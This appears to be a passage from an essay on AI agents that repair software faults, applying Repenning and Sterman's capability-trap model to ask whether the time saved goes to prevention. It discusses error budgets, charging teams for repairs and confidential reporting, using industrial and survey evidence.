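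Bainbridge warned that no simulator can include unknown faults, so training for them has to teach general strategies, such as how to solve a problem with the information at hand. In *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) extend her idea of irony to training itself, as one of several remedies that can make a problem worse. This could happen if engineers who have rehearsed the same ten failures become quicker to mistake a new failure for one of them.

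Practice incidents also don't show engineers which faults are occurring. A team could be excellent at drills and still not know that its service restarts every third night. Bainbridge's other suggestion, regular manual control, would help with both problems. If an agent makes 19 repairs a week and passes one in twenty to a person, each of eight engineers would handle a real fault about every two months. That isn't much practice, but an engineer who investigates the leak by hand may also fix it. The company should choose faults that can safely wait and hand them over during working hours.

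## Whether the time saved goes to prevention, and which incentives decide it

Practicing repairs, reading reports and removing causes all take time. Agents could free up that time by doing the routine repairs. Malik expects engineers to spend the hours they save on improving their systems, as do Papapanagiotou and colleagues. Manufacturers have had similar hopes for new tools and methods and have often been disappointed.

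*Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) tries to explain why most improvement programs fail even when their methods work. It draws on more than a dozen case studies in industries from chemicals to telecommunications. None involved AI agents, so applying its model to them is an inference.

### How daily work crowds out improvement

In the model, the output of a process depends on how many hours people work and on the capability of the process, which is how much each hour produces. Capability is a stock, meaning a quantity that can build up or run down. Time spent on improvement adds to it after a delay, which may be a few months for a simple process and several years for product development. Capability also erodes without upkeep, as machines wear and procedures go out of date. A software company's capability would include code without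 leaks, tests that catch faults, and engineers who understand the system.

When output falls short of the target, managers can press people to work longer or faster, which Repenning and Sterman call the "work harder" loop. Output rises at once, but only while the extra effort lasts. Managers can instead press for training, experiments and a search for the causes of defects, which is the "work smarter" loop. This takes longer and may fail, but an hour of successful improvement makes every later hour more productive.

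The reinvestment loop connects the two, because few organizations have hours to spare. If capability rises, people meet their targets more easily and have more time for improvement, which raises capability again. A fall in capability likewise leads to further falls, because people have to work harder to meet the same targets and have less time for improvement.

In the last loop, overworked people take shortcuts. They skip maintenance, documentation and improvement meetings, and use the time for production. Performance improves at first, because capability takes time to erode, and then gets worse. For example, a supervisor who cancels scheduled maintenance gets extra hours of output from the machine and saves the cost of the work, but the breakdowns come later. Time spent on improvement, by contrast, lowers output at first and raises it later.

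An organization that relies on shortcuts ends up in the capability trap, where it needs more and more effort to maintain its performance. In 1991, the chemical company DuPont found that it spent 10 to 30 percent more on maintenance, relative to the value of its plants, than its industry's leading companies, yet its equipment ran 10 to 15 percent less of the time. Its mechanics were so busy repairing breakdowns that they could not do the planned maintenance that would have prevented them.

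### Why managers misread the gain

Managers in the trap often don't realize it. In Repenning and Sterman's example, managers need six more productive hours a week from each worker, so they pressure the workers. The workers find two hours by cutting breaks and web surfing, and four by cutting training and improvement. The managers see output rise by six hours' worth but don't see the lost improvement time. They conclude that the pressure produced all six hours and that the workers had been slacking. When output falls months later, they apply more pressure.

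Workers make this worse by hiding problems. At one company, engineers called the weekly progress meeting the "liars' club" because everyone overstated their progress and hoped someone else's defects would surface first.

Rewards reinforce the trap, because people notice when someone fixes a failure but not when someone prevents one. One project leader told the researchers that he had risen in the organization by delivering programs in difficult situations. Managers promoted this way tend to favor people like themselves, so an organization can end up with leaders who are good at handling emergencies but have little experience preventing them.

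The model rests mainly on interviews and case histories. *Capability Traps and Self-Confirming Attribution Errors in the Dynamics of Process Improvement* (Repenning and Sterman, 2002) describes 64 interviews about two programs at one American carmaker. Repenning and Sterman picked these programs because one had clearly succeeded and the other had mostly failed. They built the model to explain such cases, so its fit with them is weaker evidence than a correct prediction would be.

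DuPont provides a better test, because a team there turned the model into a game in which employees ran an imaginary plant and saw what happened when they cut planned maintenance. Maintenance costs fell by an average of 20 percent at the plants that adopted the program, while they rose by 7 percent at 23 comparable plants. The time between pump failures also improved more than twice as fast. However, the plants that adopted the program may already have had better managers.

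### An agent in the model

An agent that repairs faults could free a company from the capability trap, because repairs would no longer use up the time for improvement. But Landry and Sterman point out in *The Capability Trap* that although working harder always takes time from improvement, freed time goes to improvement only if the organization decides to put it there. It can instead cut staff or raise its targets.

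Suppose a team of ten engineers has 400 hours a week. Its software contains 100 causes of failure, and each produces one fault a week that takes two hours to repair by hand. The team spends 200 hours on repairs, 160 on new features and 40 on prevention. Every 40 hours of feature work adds a cause and every 10 hours of prevention removes one. The team therefore adds and removes four causes a week, and the total stays at 100.

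An agent then starts repairing 90 percent of the faults, which frees 180 hours a week. The table compares two uses of that time. In both, engineers still repair the remaining faults, and feature time rises or falls to offset any change in those repair hours.

| | At the start | After 26 weeks | After 52 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All 180 hours go to features** | | | |
| Faults a week | 100 | 210 | 307 |
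| Faults that people repair | 10 | 21 | 31 |
| Hours a week for features | 340 | 318 | 299 |
| **50 of the 180 hours go to prevention** | | | |
| Faults a week | 100 | 57 | 20 |
| Faults that people repair | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| Hours a week for features | 290 | 299 | 306 |

If all the time saved goes to features, faults triple in a year. But the agent looks like a great success, because people repair only 31 faults a week, compared with 100 before the team had it. The team has also become dependent on the agent, since repairing every fault by hand would now take more than 600 hours a week and the team has 400.

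The team that invests in prevention starts with 50 fewer hours a week for features, and its weekly hours catch up in week 45. Over the whole year, it spends about 6 percent less time on features. A manager whose bonus depends on this year's features would therefore have a good reason to neglect prevention.

The numbers are invented, and the result depends on how many causes new features add. In this example, 36 of the freed hours, or one fifth, would be enough to keep faults at 100 a week. The team would need fewer hours if AI-written code had fewer faults or if the agent removed some causes itself, and more if the remaining causes were harder to find.

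Google's plans suggest how the time agents save can be committed in advance. Papapanagiotou and colleagues want agents to hold the cost of operations steady while development becomes up to four times as fast. In *Example Error Budget Policy*, a template from Google's reliability guidance, Thurgood (2018) attributes roughly 70 percent of outages to changes. If those outages quadrupled and the others stayed the same, the total would be 3.1 times as high. Google could then hold costs steady only if each outage cost about a third as much to handle, and all of that saving would go to handling the additional outages.

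This is a target, though, not a record of how Google's engineers spend their time. The paper also proposes ways to prevent faults, such as keeping the AI that writes the code separate from the AI that writes its tests, so that they don't both make the same mistake. If these measures work, outages need not increase in proportion to the number of changes.

### What engineers do with the time they save

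The most relevant survey comes from Catchpoint, which sells monitoring tools. Every year it asks reliability engineers how much of their work is toil. Google's *Eliminating Toil* defines toil as manual, repetitive work that a machine could do and that leaves the service no better. Restarting a leaking service by hand is a typical example.

According to Catchpoint's *SRE Report* (2026), toil declined between 2020 and 2024, then rose to a median of 34 percent of working time in the 2026 report. The size of the latest rise is unclear because Catchpoint gives the previous year's figure as 20 percent, while APMdigest's *Maximizing Resilience*, an account of the 2025 report, gives 30 percent. Either way, toil rose while AI tools were spreading.

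Forty-nine percent of respondents said AI had reduced their toil, 35 percent saw no change and 16 percent said their toil had increased. Managers were more likely than the engineers who did the work to report a reduction. Catchpoint suggests that managers notice faster summaries and shorter meetings, while engineers have to check what the tools did. This resembles the six-hour example, in which managers saw the gain but not where it came from. However, the figures are people's own estimates, and toil may have risen because companies were running more software.

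DORA, a research program at Google, surveys software teams more broadly. Its *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) found that AI adoption increases both how much software teams deliver and how unstable their releases are. As quoted by RedMonk (2025), the report also associates AI with a higher share of time spent on valuable work, but with similar levels of burnout. According to TechTarget, one of DORA's hypotheses is that developers relieved of routine coding have more time to deploy code. The model predicts this combination of more output and less stability when saved time goes to features, although hastily written code could have the same effect.

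In *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, Choudhuri, Butler and colleagues (2026) asked Microsoft developers in August 2026 what AI let them do that they couldn't do before. Of 331 developers, 45 percent described doing familiar work faster, and 9.7 percent described doing work they had previously put off. Some of the postponed work was preventive. For example, one developer was rewriting old functions "as a side project," which the team once had to set aside time and people to do. But only 8.9 percent of the developers invited responded, and the question was about new abilities rather than hours.

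The *State of AI Impact in Engineering Q2 Report* from DX, which sells measurement tools, puts the average time saved at more than six hours a week. Yet the balance between new features and maintenance stayed about the same for four quarters. Maintenance can mean either repairing faults or removing their causes, so the stable balance doesn't show whether prevention increased.

Two studies from 2026 suggest that engineers who use AI still face pressure to take shortcuts. In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026), more engineers thought their testing time had fallen than thought it had risen, though they may have been testing faster. *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience Between Developing Software With and Without* (2026) reports that engineers who use AI still do repetitive tasks, probably because deadlines leave them little reason to write code that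 others can reuse. Repenning and Sterman heard the same complaint a generation earlier from a company whose engineers saved time by not adding their designs to a shared library.

Reports from operations teams are vaguer about where the saved time goes. Meta's investigation system, described in *DrP* (2025), cut the steps in three sample investigations by a factor of 4 to 20 and lets experts spend their hours "on other projects," which could be prevention or new features. None of these sources tracks an operations team's hours before and after it adopted a repair agent, so the evidence that saved time goes mostly to output is indirect.

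### Measuring recurrence and charging for repairs

A company that judges its engineers and agents by repair speed gives them little reason to prevent faults. It could also measure how often faults recur and how many occur in total, including those the agent repairs. In the example above, managers would then see the total of 307 faults a week as well as the 31 that people handled.

The best evidence for such measures comes from heavy industry. An oil refinery in Lima, Ohio, adopted DuPont's game in 1994 and tracked how long its pumps ran between failures. The average rose from 12 months to 58, and annual failures fell from more than 640 in 1991 to 131 in 1998. But most employees also took part in the game and dozens of teams worked on improvements, so the gains were not due to the measurement alone.

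Teams can improve their recurrence figures without preventing anything. For example, the payments team could schedule nightly restarts. The memory would never fill, so the agent would never detect a fault, but the leak would remain. Counting scheduled restarts as repairs would close this loophole, but a team could still give each recurrence a different name or raise the alert threshold.

Another remedy is to charge each repair to the team that owns the cause. *Eliminating Toil* warns that if reliability engineers are too willing to do routine work, developers have an incentive to give them more of it. Developers meet no objection from an agent, so they have even less reason to correct faults that it can repair.

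The price a team is charged for each repair strongly affects how soon prevention pays for itself. The assistant that D'Antonio and Xie studied cost an average of 1.2 cents per incident, but it only assessed tickets. If an agent that also makes repairs cost a hundred times as much, or $1.20 per incident, ten restarts a month would cost the payments team $12. A six-hour correction at $100 an hour would then take more than four years to pay for itself. If the company instead charged $50 per restart, the price of half an hour of an engineer's time, the correction would pay for itself in a little over a month.

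Such a charge could also encourage a team to switch off the agent and let customers suffer outages, so an outage has to cost the team more than a repair. Teams will also dispute who is responsible for a fault, especially when it involves a shared library. Google's warning about toil comes from experience, but it is not evidence that charging for repairs reduces faults.

### Error budgets

Many software companies already hold teams accountable for unreliability with an error budget, which is the amount of failure that a service's reliability target allows. If the target is for 99.9 percent of requests to succeed and the service receives a million requests in four weeks, 1,000 of them can fail. Under Thurgood's policy, a team that exceeds its budget must stop all releases except urgent fixes and security patches until the service meets its target again.

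The policy also requires preventive work in some cases before the budget runs out. If one incident uses more than 20 percent of the four-week budget, the team must write an incident report with at least one top-priority task that addresses the cause. If one class of outage uses more than 20 percent over a quarter, the team must plan work on it for the next quarter.

Quiet repairs bypass all of this. The restarts keep payments from failing, so the leak uses none of the budget. The policy even lets a team keep working on features if errors that affected no users were mistakenly counted against the budget. That is reasonable if the goal is to protect customers, but a better agent leaves the team with fewer obligations to remove the causes of failures.

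Fast repair can also satisfy the rules after customers have noticed a failure. Google Cloud describes a faulty release that used 70 percent of a service's 30-day error budget before the team rolled it back. The team found the bad change and wrote an incident report. But if engineers judge that kind of failure to be rare or "adequately mitigated," the policy requires no further escalation, which Google Cloud says is meant to favor development speed.

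A company could count part of the harm each repair prevents against its error budget. Suppose each restart of the payment service prevents 300 failed requests, and the company counts a tenth of them. Thirty restarts in a quarter would use 900 of the 3,250 errors in the budget, or about 28 percent. That exceeds the 20 percent limit for a class of outage, so the team would have to plan work on the leak. Without the agent, the leak would cause 9,000 failed requests and stop releases.

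The tenth is arbitrary, and the team could understate the harm or ask for a looser reliability target. Counting repairs in full would leave a team with nothing to gain by preventing an outage, and stopping all releases over faults that no customer noticed makes little sense. Google Cloud (2018) suggests a milder response for services that miss their targets. A team that normally spends 95 percent of its time on features and 5 percent on reliability could split its time equally until the service recovers.

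### Reserving hours and crediting prevention

Google has long limited toil to half of its reliability engineers' time, because toil can otherwise grow to fill all of it. A team that exceeds the limit has to find out why. In Google's surveys at the time it wrote *Eliminating Toil*, these engineers spent an average of about 33 percent of their time on toil.

Agents make this warning less useful. Restarts done by an agent don't count toward the limit on toil, so a team can stay well under it as its faults multiply. A minimum number of hours for prevention would work better than a maximum for toil. Those hours would need to be defined more narrowly than the other half of an engineer's time at Google, which can go to adding features as well as reducing toil.

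Hours reserved for prevention also have to come in long enough blocks. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026), more than half of those workers saved two hours or less. An engineer who saves twenty minutes a day can easily spend them on messages, but removing the cause of a failure may take most of an uninterrupted day.

In the successful programs that Repenning and Sterman studied, leaders often explicitly assigned the freed time to further improvement. This fits their model, but they don't report a test of reserved hours alone. The refinery in Lima had to accept a 30 percent rise in maintenance costs during the first six months. Its managers were ready for this because they had seen the same rise in the game.

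Arrangements that protect prevention work are easily undone. A member of DuPont's team predicted that once problems declined, the company would take people away and the problems would return. Company-wide cost cuts later weakened the program. In software, only 6 percent of respondents in APMdigest's *SRE Report 2026* have protected time for learning. D'Antonio and Xie's engineers were expected to update their runbook, but nobody enforced this and active incidents came first. A team under pressure can also label feature work as prevention, so managers need to check whether the faults the team worked on have become less common.

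Giving people credit for removing the causes of failures would give them a reason to spend the saved time on prevention. Such credit was hard to give in the factories that Repenning and Sterman studied because nobody could point to the breakdowns that hadn't happened. An agent's repair log makes this easier. If the payment service needed ten restarts a month for six months and then none for the next three, the engineer who fixed the leak can reasonably claim to have prevented about thirty restarts.

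The return on prevention can be large. A team at the Lima refinery spent two weeks and $5,000 to stop burning off butane, which saved $1.5 million a year. Some of its members had known about the problem and its solution for eight years, but had believed that there was no time for such work and that the problem was beyond their control.

Rewarding people for the number of causes they remove would encourage them to pick trivial ones, or even to write faults they could remove later. It would be better to reward them for repairs avoided, and to compare each service with its long-run average, because a service that has an unusually bad month will probably have a better one next, whether or not anyone improves it. If the company rewarded low fault rates as well as falling ones, the team that never wrote the leak would also get the credit it deserves.

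### Protecting people who report

Every charge or target gives people a reason to hide faults. The engineers in the liars' club feared their managers, and development engineers at another company had a motto of never revealing a problem until they had the solution. An agent doesn't have this fear, but people decide what it records and who gets its reports.

Aviation deals with this by protecting people who report. In the United States, pilots, controllers and mechanics can send confidential reports to NASA, which removes their names before sharing what it learns. The aviation regulator generally doesn't use the reports to punish people, and it can waive the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it promptly. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. This system is how Norman got the captain's account of the fuel leak that the autopilot had hidden.

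NASA is independent of the airlines and the regulator, whereas a software company would have to promise not to punish its own employees. The company would also find it harder to offer confidentiality when an agent's log already shows which service failed and who wrote the code. It could still leave names out of the reports and repair counts out of performance reviews. An engineer could then admit to skipping a load test without risking a bonus.

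People who are protected when they report a fault can abuse that protection by waiting until they are about to be caught, or by reporting the same fault repeatedly instead of fixing it. A time limit on the protection helps with both problems. A company that charges teams for repairs could waive the charge for 60 days after a team reports a fault itself. The payments team would then lose nothing by reporting the leak, and would have two months to fix it before being charged for the restarts.
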